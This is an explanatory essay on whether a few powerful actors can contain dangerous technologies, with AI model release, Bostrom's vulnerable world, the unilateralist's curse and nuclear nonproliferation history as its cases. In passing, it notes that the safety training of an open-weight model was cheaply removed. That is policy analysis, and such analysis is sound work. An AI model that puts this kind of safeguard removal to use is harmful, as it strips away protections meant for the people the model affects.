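# Can restraint by a few powerful actors contain a dangerous technology once many people can use it?

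## Gatekeepers, restraint and diffusion: what the question asks

Some dangerous technologies have stayed with a few governments or companies for decades. Others began that way but are now within reach of anyone with a modest budget. Whether the first owners can contain a technology by holding back themselves and keeping others out is an old question in arms control. It is now a practical question in AI policy, because companies and governments are already acting on assumptions about the answer. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), predicted that such abilities would soon spread. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, written by American and Chinese members of a standing dialogue on AI and national security,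 asks whether their two governments could work together against misuse by people not acting for any government.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, set out the modern form of this worry in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had for a time required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale work. He expected the dangerous technologies of the new century, which he took to be genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, to require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials. He proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous. This remedy is poorly suited to the problem he described, because if knowledge is enough, a decision by the leading laboratories to stop does little about everyone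 else who has that knowledge, unless the laboratories stop early enough that it is never produced. Much of the later argument is about whether these technologies still require something scarce that would make the decision of a few actors matter.

A *gatekeeper* is an actor whose consent others need before they can obtain or use a capability. For example, a company that makes DNA to order is a gatekeeper because it can refuse customers. A gatekeeper's power usually comes from a *chokepoint*, which is a scarce input (a material, machine, skill or service) that the capability requires. Nuclear bombs, for instance, require enriched uranium or plutonium.

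*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability to more people as barriers of cost, skill and secrecy fall. For example, training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). At its furthest, diffusion reaches the *hobbyist*, a person or small group with their own money, ordinary equipment and no institution behind them, such as someone who runs a downloaded AI model on a gaming computer. Most hobbyists mean no harm, which is part of the difficulty, because a rule strict enough to stop the few who do will also restrict all the others.

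*Restraint* is a decision not to build, use or share a technology, made by those who could. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), lists many candidate cases, including the radiological "death dust" weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up. Maas reserves the word for withholding a technology indefinitely and treats delay separately, but a laboratory that waits a year before releasing something also exercises a weaker kind of restraint.

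*Denial* means measures that keep others from getting a capability, and export controls are the standard example. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points out that many of the export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict prohibited chemicals and their ingredients. They do much less to restrict information on how toxic the chemicals are or how to make them.

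Containment usually needs both restraint and denial. If a government keeps advanced computer chips from a rival, but a company at home publishes an AI model built on the same kind of chips, the rival can download the model. If the company keeps its model private, but nobody controls the chips, a competitor can buy some and build its own model. Restraint can work by itself only while the technology is too hard for others to build even when nobody tries to stop them.

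### Three things "contained" can mean

A technology might count as contained under any of three outcomes. The outcome is *prevented* if the capability never gets past its first holders, *delayed* if others get it some years later than they would have, and *spread but tolerable* if everybody has it but the damage stays bearable. People who disagree about containment are often talking about different outcomes.

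In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it diffuses, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and then the wider impact. This separates prevention and delay, which act on the first two steps, from tolerable spread, which depends on the last three. In their example, a criminal has an AI model write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, gets into the company's files and sells the contents to a foreign state. The company could make staff contact details harder to find, teach staff to spot such emails, let very few people open the most sensitive files, or plant false documents among the real ones. None of these measures makes the AI model less available. Road traffic is a more familiar example. Pedestrian deaths in Britain rose and then fell, partly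 because of speed limits and safety campaigns, while people kept their cars.

Delay is the outcome that people most often mistake for one of the other two. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, reports in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that many who call for AI nonproliferation sound as if they want to stop the spread for good, but that some, when pressed, want a year or two for defenders to get ready. The useful quantity here is the *head start*, the time defenders have between a capability's first appearance and its general availability. (Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer".) The head start can be lengthened by delaying general availability or by seeing the capability coming sooner, for example by testing a new model, before anyone else has one like it, to see whether it helps novices make biological weapons.

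Toner also distinguishes two possible targets for policy. One is the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. The other is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. The cost of reaching the frontier keeps rising, while the cost of reaching a fixed level falls, often quickly, once somebody has got there. Toner compares this falling cost to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have reason to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

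So the same measure can succeed against some actors and fail against others. Toner notes that chip export controls will not stop a person from stacking eight chips in a basement, but they could plausibly limit how many players can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that frontier models need. That might count as containment for a government worried about a rival state, but not for one worried about terrorists.

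### How AI models are made and released

A current AI model is a program that has learned from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. It stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts influence one another. Training adjusts those numbers until the output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and machines to run them on can use the model.

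*Training compute* is the total arithmetic used in this process. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act, cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A machine doing a hundred trillion operations a second, about the pace of a strong gaming graphics card, would need more than 3,000 years to do that many. A legal line like this, above which duties apply to the developer, is a *compute threshold*.

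Most of the computation used to develop a model has traditionally gone into the first stage, pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous body of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. These requirements make computing power look like a chokepoint.

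*Post-training* is further training of the base model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. It uses less compute than pre-training, and Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Some researchers have passed on advanced abilities this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward, because the student needs an existing teacher, but it can help others catch up. It requires only the teacher's outputs, so it works even when the teacher's owner has never released the weights.

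The weights of a *closed model* stay with the developer, and others use the model through a service. The developer can therefore apply *access control*, a rule or technical barrier that decides who may use the model or which of its abilities. According to Toh and Jain, the developer can also watch for abuse, limit how much anyone uses the model, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter, and the developer has none of these powers over downloaded copies. Websites can take the files down, which stops casual users, but people who already have a copy can pass it on. They can also undo the safety training. Toh and Jain cite researchers who did this to a large version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

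Open-weight release lets people without hundreds of millions of dollars study a good model, adapt it to a minority language, or run it without sending private data to a company. Because of such releases, the *lag* between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one matters to any attempt at containment. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the lead of closed models at less than a year on prominent tests. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put it at only several months.

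### The argument in five premises

The case for control by a few, in the form that gives it the best chance, goes like this:

1. The capability needs an input that few people hold.
2. That input stays scarce.
3. The few who hold it hold back, and agree with one another to do so.
4. Society can absorb whatever leaks.
5. The control costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all five premises are true, a few powerful actors can contain the technology. Which premises must hold, and for how long, depends on the kind of containment one wants. Prevention is the most demanding because the first three must hold permanently, and if the technology is easy to copy, a single published copy is enough to end it. Delay requires those three to hold only for a while, but the fourth must become true before the time runs out, or the harm is merely postponed. Tolerable spread is possible even if the first three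 fail completely, as long as the fourth holds strongly enough.

Nuclear weapons and AI seem to differ most on the first two premises. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nuclear control was at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get around, and that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck because its core techniques are well known. That argument may be too hasty for frontier AI, which depends on physical chips that very few organisations can afford. It looks much stronger for any fixed capability a few years on. The sections on nuclear weapons, on biological weapons, and on encryption, printed guns and banknotes cover the historical evidence for and against these two premises. The sections on how AI capability reaches people with small budgets and on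 limits set in terms of computing power cover the evidence from AI.

The number of laboratories is as much a problem for the third premise as their motives are. If nine out of ten keep their weights private, the tenth can still publish. Each laboratory knows this, and one that expects a less careful competitor to build the technology anyway has a reason to go first. It may even believe that going first is the responsible choice. "Whether the few who lead will hold back" covers the motives and the record, and "Restricting who may use the strongest models" covers how well restraint works when a company also wants to sell the model.

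Whether the fourth premise holds depends heavily on the kind of harm. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the owners of the strongest models could use them to find software flaws before others can exploit those flaws with weaker models. They doubt that the same approach would work in biotechnology, where the attacker may have a large advantage even against a defender with better tools. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on whether most measures for making society more resilient work against AI risks. The sections "Why danger grows with the number of people who hold a capability" and "Whether defenders can use the time that restriction buys" discuss this premise further.

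Advocates of control most easily skip the fifth premise, which "What it costs to leave control with a few" examines. Anderljung and Hazell describe a trade-off between misuse and use, in which a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces abuse. They still think restrictions on a capability can be right when other measures fall short, the possible harm is high and the restriction can be narrowly targeted. Narrow targeting gets harder as the second premise weakens. A government can watch a handful of companies while a capability needs a giant data centre, but once the capability runs on ordinary machines, a government that still wants to prevent misuse has to control what people may download and publish. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to require licences for releasing models, restrictions on open weights and further measures over time. They estimate the resulting lead over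 the public at a few months at most.

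## Why danger grows with the number of people who hold a capability

The case for control by a few depends on the premise that a dangerous capability does more harm when many people hold it than when only a few do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for this premise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes".

Bostrom thinks the world was lucky that nuclear bombs are hard to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also found a way to set off a nuclear explosion using only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, with no enriched uranium or plutonium. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If he got the US government to ban nuclear physics outside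 secure facilities, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder what the secret was. Some of them would work it out, as would scientists in other countries. After a few cities were destroyed, the government might try to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs.

The obstacle was the material, never the energy. According to Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), electricity with as much energy as a one-kilotonne explosion costs on the order of $50,000.

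Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everybody condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

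"Easy nukes" is an example of a *Type-1 vulnerability*, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. (Bostrom's remedy is surveillance close enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack.) The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still pose this danger. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could in that time make a germ that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years. So how many holders is too many depends on how much damage one of them can do.

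### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose that *n* people hold a capability, and that each has the same small probability *p* of causing a disaster with it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million per year, this gives:

| Holders | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance in ten years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
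|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0009% | 0.009% | 77,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 69 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99.995% | 0.7 |

Nine states have nuclear weapons. For the other end of the table, *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017), which uses the same formula, counts about 1.5 million names on scientific papers about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. Sotos does not think that all these people could make a dangerous organism today, but he worries that a few more inventions could quite quickly enable some of them to do so.

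The table gives a government the same *p* as a private person, which understates the risk from governments. When the risks are small, the total is roughly *n* times *p*. If each of nine states had a one in 1,000 chance per year of starting a disaster, the total would be 0.9% a year, about the same as for 10,000 people at one in a million. Sotos counts only two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, as able to end civilisation with nuclear weapons. Even with only two, each must have an annual probability below about 0.035% for civilisation to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. States also have motives that hobbyists lack. Bostrom has a separate category for technologies that reward whoever strikes first, where a handful of ordinary governments is enough for catastrophe. Restricting a capability to a few holders therefore lowers the total risk only if each of them is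 not far more dangerous than a typical member of the public.

*p* probably also changes as a technology spreads. People who want to destroy a city have more reason than most to learn how, so they probably make up a larger share of the first outsiders to get the capability than of the millions who later get it by accident, for example by buying a better computer. In that case the formula understates the danger from the early outsiders and overstates what the later millions add. Other factors push *p* up over time. Bostrom points out that the first holders may all be specialists in one kind of laboratory, whose employers can screen them, and that after one attack everybody knows such attacks are possible. It is hard to say which effect is larger. But for the total risk to stay level while the number of holders grows from 10,000 to a million, the average *p* would have to fall a hundredfold,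 and it is difficult to see why it would fall that far.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed set of people, so a society could lower *p* on purpose. He thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce a good part of the residual, and that fighting them, along with deradicalisation, would shrink it. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker, a thousand, or a hundred thousand. Halving the residual helps only if the number required lies between the new size and the old one. If the number could fall in any of three to six tenfold ranges, all equally likely, the chance that it lies between those two sizes is 5 to 10%.

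The same reasoning applies to *n*, which is a problem for advocates of denial. If nobody knows how many attackers a technology requires, halving the number of people with access helps as little as halving the residual. To matter much, a control has to cut the number of people with access by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the formula. Attackers copy each other and share ideologies, and the same police forces watch many of them. If all holders always made the same decision, a million would be no more likely to cause a disaster than one. More realistically, suppose that *p* is either zero for everybody or two in a million for everybody, with equal probability. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one disaster among a million holders falls from 63% to 43%. The expected number of disasters does not change,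 so they are more clustered. This is an improvement if a single use is enough to end civilisation, but not with "easy nukes", where civilisation could survive the loss of one city but perhaps not of several hundred.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even people with good intentions become more dangerous as their number grows. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member wants what is best for the world, estimates the value of the step with some random error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. Since one member is enough, the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more that member is likely to overestimate the step's value.

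Suppose several unselfish actors each estimate the value of a harmful step whose true value is −1. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the actors are not optimistic on average. Each goes ahead only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 58% with five actors and 97% with twenty.

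Bostrom and his co-authors give several real cases. In 1859, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia, and one landowner did so that he could hunt them. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A company that publishes the weights of an AI model while its competitors hold theirs back is in a similar position to the magazine's staff.

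The model assumes independent errors, but experts read the same papers and talk to each other. If half of the variance in everyone's error comes from a shared mistake, the chances above become 41% for five actors and 65% for twenty. This weakens the curse, but adding actors still makes it worse. The risk also depends on how bad the step is. With a true value of −3 instead of −1, and independent errors, twenty actors go wrong less than 3% of the time, while a thousand go wrong 74% of the time. A small group is therefore mostly at risk when the decision is close, while a very large one can also take steps that are clearly harmful. But if there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be, a sufficiently terrible step never happens, however many people could take it, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) noted in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper.

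A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that sensible people would not behave like this. If a researcher thinks a paper would do good, her choice matters only if nobody else publishes it, and in that case the others have probably judged it harmful. Since they are as competent as she is, she should doubt her own judgement. But if everybody reasons that way and keeps silent, their silence stops being evidence. The solution is for each researcher with a favourable opinion to publish only some of the time. In the post's example, there are fifteen researchers, each right 75% of the time, and those with a favourable opinion publish about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then comes out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all simply follow their opinions. A majority vote lets a harmful paper through less than 2% of the time.

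Bostrom and his co-authors made much the same point. They calculate that a person deciding alone should go ahead if their estimate is positive, but that each member of a group of four should do so only if their estimate is above 1. They doubt that real people make this adjustment. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, some of them elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. On the whole, people acted alone too often, because they went ahead when their own information slightly favoured it and gave too little weight to what others might know. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which held them back somewhat, particularly when only a few people could act and those few knew that the stakes were high. This is a small piece of direct evidence that each person is more careful when few people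 hold a capability.

Another objection is that people who acted alone have done the world a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and presumably most of his colleagues with access to them would have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that the curse may have done good in more deferential times by correcting excessive caution, but that modern science is no longer so cautious. The objection still has some force, because the model is symmetrical. If the true value of a step is +1, one actor misses the opportunity 16% of the time, and five actors almost never do. More holders leave fewer good ideas unused but also try more bad ones, which is worse overall only where a single mistake can do more harm than many successes do good.

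Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks the curse matters where no later check will catch a mistake, which is mostly the case with very rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. By contrast, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should pass it on to the next stage of testing, because the later stages exist to catch such problems. Markets and courts also put individual misjudgements to good use.

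People can also agree to decide together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists halted their research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for resuming the work.

### Why small groups cooperate more easily

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a shared interest will not necessarily act on it. Suppose an inspection system costs $10 million a year and prevents $100 million of damage. If five states share the benefit equally, each gains $20 million, and any one of them would pay for the whole system if it had to. If a hundred states share it, each gains $1 million and would rather let the others pay. Olson concluded that large groups usually need coercion or a private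 reward to get their members to contribute.

This does not hold for every shared good. Some goods cost the same no matter how many people enjoy them, and a larger group is more likely to include someone rich or keen enough to provide them alone. Group size matters in a different way when the result depends on the least reliable member. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished goods by how individual efforts combine. Under a *weakest-link* rule, everyone gets the level of the smallest contribution, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. Under a *best-shot* rule, everyone gets the level of the largest contribution, as when any one person's effort might win a prize that benefits them all.

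Containing a dangerous capability is close to a weakest-link good, because a secret is only as safe as the most careless person who knows it. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, a book on goods that the whole world shares, says that weakest-link goods depend on the states that contribute the least. He puts "mutual restraint", or agreeing on what states ought not to do, in a separate category. An agreement not to spread a dangerous technology has features of both, because states must refrain from spreading it and the agreement works only if the least willing state complies.

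Hirshleifer's result at first seems encouraging for such agreements. He showed that people shirk less under the weakest-link rule than in the ordinary case, where efforts simply add up, and more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can make up for another person's low effort, so anyone who shirks loses the benefit too. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the pattern.

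But this helps only if every member wants the good, and a member of the apocalyptic residual does not. Holders with good incentives can also fail through incompetence. If each holder has an independent 99% chance of guarding a secret properly, nine holders will all succeed 91% of the time, a hundred 37% of the time, and a thousand almost never.

Small groups have problems of their own. When an agreement needs everyone's consent, a single member can block it, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have often done. A small group may also cooperate at everyone else's expense. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, where society is better off if each boss is inclined to leave.

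### Is destruction getting easier?

All of this describes what happens if many people get a capability for mass destruction, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that things are moving that way. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post on Bostrom's paper of the same name, Hanson notes that many people in technology believe guns, bombs, germs and hacking are letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could have 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse and who had looked for a strong trend in the damage that small actors do and found none. By one index of how deadly weapons are, Sandberg found that an AK-47 and a nuclear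 bomb are about equal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large teams.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that an era of mass destruction by individuals has already begun, but it is weaker evidence about the future. Governments have worked hard to keep nuclear material and dangerous germs away from private people, so the trend may be flat partly because of the controls whose usefulness is in question. Bostrom's hypothesis also doesn't depend on a trend, because one sufficiently bad discovery would be enough.

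Such a discovery can also be hard to predict. Nielsen describes an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire is practically unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers it. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release its oxygen, so anybody with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants would find the idea absurd until they had learned much more chemistry. Nielsen does not conclude that Earth has a similar weakness. He sets out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such discoveries are extremely unlikely, and notes that which hypothesis is right depends on accidents of history as well as on physics. For example, whether a new virus can cause a pandemic depends on what people's immune systems have already been exposed to.

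Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. It is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that would justify more government against an unlikely disaster that more government would cause. Calculating how danger grows with the number of people who hold a capability cannot settle this, because it covers only the first kind of disaster.

### Defenders multiply too

When a capability spreads, people who want to protect others also get it, and they vastly outnumber the attackers. Sotos allows for this by counting in *n* only those who could succeed despite the defences, so better defences reduce *n*. To keep the risk from rising, defences must improve as fast as access grows. If the number of people who could attempt an attack rises from 10,000 to a million, for example, defenders must stop 99% of the attempts that would previously have succeeded.

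Sotos gives several reasons to doubt that they can do this in biology. There may be very many possible attacks, each needing its own defence. Unless everybody can be vaccinated in advance, somebody has to notice the outbreak, identify the germ, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease takes hold. Officials also have to decide in time to use it. Against some attacks there may be no defence at all. His reasons are weaker for software, where a correction can reach millions of machines within hours, though machines whose owners never install it stay vulnerable.

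Hirshleifer's two rules help explain why more defenders do not necessarily mean more defence. Finding a remedy is often a best-shot good, since one working vaccine or software fix can serve everybody. People are most inclined to wait for someone else to provide this kind of good. Nielsen likewise observes that markets undersupply safety because those who pay for it cannot keep the benefit to themselves. A few rich holders may therefore be better at finding remedies than many poor ones. Applying the remedy is often a weakest-link good, so larger numbers again make defence harder.

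Attackers also have the advantage of not needing to wait for one another. Sotos considers 10,000 people able to end civilisation, each with a one in ten million chance per year of doing so, a tenth of the figure in the table above. The chance of disaster then reaches 1% after ten years. He contrasts this with how slowly medicine produces new treatments for infections; there is still no vaccine for the common cold.

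## Nuclear weapons: control through a scarce material

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University. There are nine today. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. (South Africa also built a few bombs and later dismantled them.)

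If danger grows with the number of holders, this is a very good result, and advocates of control by a few have no better example. It is harder to say how much of it is due to the controls. Kennedy was describing an outcome he wanted to prevent, and governments then spent decades working to prevent it, partly by restricting technology and partly by giving one another reasons not to want a bomb.

### Why the material is hard to get

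The most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). Fissile material sustains the chain reaction. It can be either plutonium, which forms inside nuclear reactors, or uranium with an unusually high share of uranium-235, a slightly lighter version of the element. *Enrichment* means raising that share.

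A nuclear bomb needs little material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, plans its inspections around a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these are planning figures, which allow for losses in manufacturing, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. People often mistake the IAEA's figures for the minimum that a bomb needs. Inspectors aim to visit often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. If the IAEA also adopted 4 kg, it would need about twice as many inspections of plutonium, and it is already chronically short of money.

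Making even a few kilograms of bomb-grade uranium used to take a giant factory. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and it is chemically identical to the rest, so a plant has to separate the atoms by a tiny difference in weight. The United States did this during the Second World War at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, by a method called gaseous diffusion. According to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the main plant was a single building that covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and used three times as much electricity as Detroit to make enough material for about 20 bombs a year. Very few governments could afford such a plant, and none could have hidden it for long.

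### How the treaty, the inspectors and the suppliers work together

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five states that already had the bomb kept it and promised to disarm eventually. The other members promised never to get one and to accept permanent inspections, called *safeguards*, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency has narrower arrangements with India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and inspects only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers.

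Wood and colleagues explain that safeguards are supposed to deter a government from making a bomb by detecting the attempt early enough for other governments to step in. Safeguards cannot physically stop the attempt. The countries that export nuclear equipment slow it down by coordinating through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the group's guidelines, reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), members should not authorise transfers of enrichment plants, or of plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, unless the buyer belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it. A state outside the treaty therefore loses its suppliers, while a state inside it that wants to cheat has to do without imports or smuggle them, which gives inspectors more time to notice.

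The weak point is that enrichment also has a peaceful use. Most power reactors run on slightly enriched uranium, and a plant that supplies one large reactor could instead make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of bombs a year. Wood and colleagues note that buying enrichment abroad is usually cheaper. But even if domestic enrichment cost three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more, so a government can plausibly justify its plant as insurance against losing foreign supply. Many governments also resent the bargain because none of the original nuclear powers has disarmed.

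### Designing a bomb from library books

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment, a secret test of whether secrecy about bomb design was the main reason so few countries had the bomb. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon that would give a small country some influence abroad. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

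The three could use only published literature and unclassified help from the laboratory, including computing. They had to communicate with their supervisors in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might give something away. They chose plutonium and the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem. In about three person-years they produced a design that was too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima bomb.

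Nobody built the weapon, and not everyone was convinced it would work. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, thought the physicists had no good grounds for confidence in the size of the explosion. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), found nothing in the summary report to suggest that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work. However, according to other documents in the National Security Archive's collection, Frank told officials at the later briefings that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department announcement described the design as workable. Censors have removed most of the technical content, so outsiders cannot check whether the design would have worked.

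Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that blueprints alone convey much less than people assume, because many of the skills come only with practice, which matters even more for biological weapons. But a government that wants a bomb can usually find a few good physicists. The more serious obstacle is the cost of producing the plutonium, which is much higher than the cost of the design. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build, nearly $600 million in today's money, and another $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees.

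### Where a hobbyist stops

David Hahn, a teenager in Michigan, tried to build a breeder reactor in his mother's potting shed as part of a project for a Boy Scout merit badge, Ken Silverstein reported in Harper's Magazine (1998). A breeder reactor makes more fissile material than it consumes. Hahn collected radioactive material from consumer products, and Scientific American's *Book review* of Silverstein's later book on the case calls the chemistry impressive. According to *David Hahn* on Kris Yotam's wiki, he built a crude neutron source but never a working reactor. In August 1994 the police stopped him over something else, found suspicious material in his car and worried that he had an atomic bomb. The Environmental Protection Agency cleaned up the property ten months later. The shed was radioactive enough that it could have put the area's 40,000 residents at risk.

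None of the controls described above stopped Hahn. He didn't need to import anything, no inspector was looking for him, and the police found him by luck. But he could not have built a nuclear weapon, because the small amounts of radioactive substances in consumer products cannot be turned into kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A hobbyist can still contaminate a neighbourhood with them. The great advantage of a physical chokepoint is that governments can prevent the destruction of a city by guarding a limited number of sites, without having to watch every hobbyist.

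### The centrifuge and the Khan network

This chokepoint weakened when the *gas centrifuge* replaced gaseous diffusion, because a much smaller plant could then make the kilograms of fissile material that a bomb still needs. A centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards. According to the MIT lecture, about 2,500 centrifuges in a space the size of a high-school gymnasium can now make enough material for 20 bombs a year, as much as the Oak Ridge plant made. That is less than a seventieth of Oak Ridge's floor space.

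For some time only nuclear-armed states and their close allies had centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment company. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, he copied centrifuge blueprints. He then returned to Pakistan and used the blueprints and his business contacts in Europe to build the plant that enriched the uranium for Pakistan's first bomb.

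A. Q. Khan later sold old Pakistani parts and blueprints on the black market. Iran received its first drawings and components in 1987, and Libya bought some too. Iraq declined because it suspected a sting operation. By 2002 there were reports that North Korea had also been in contact with him.

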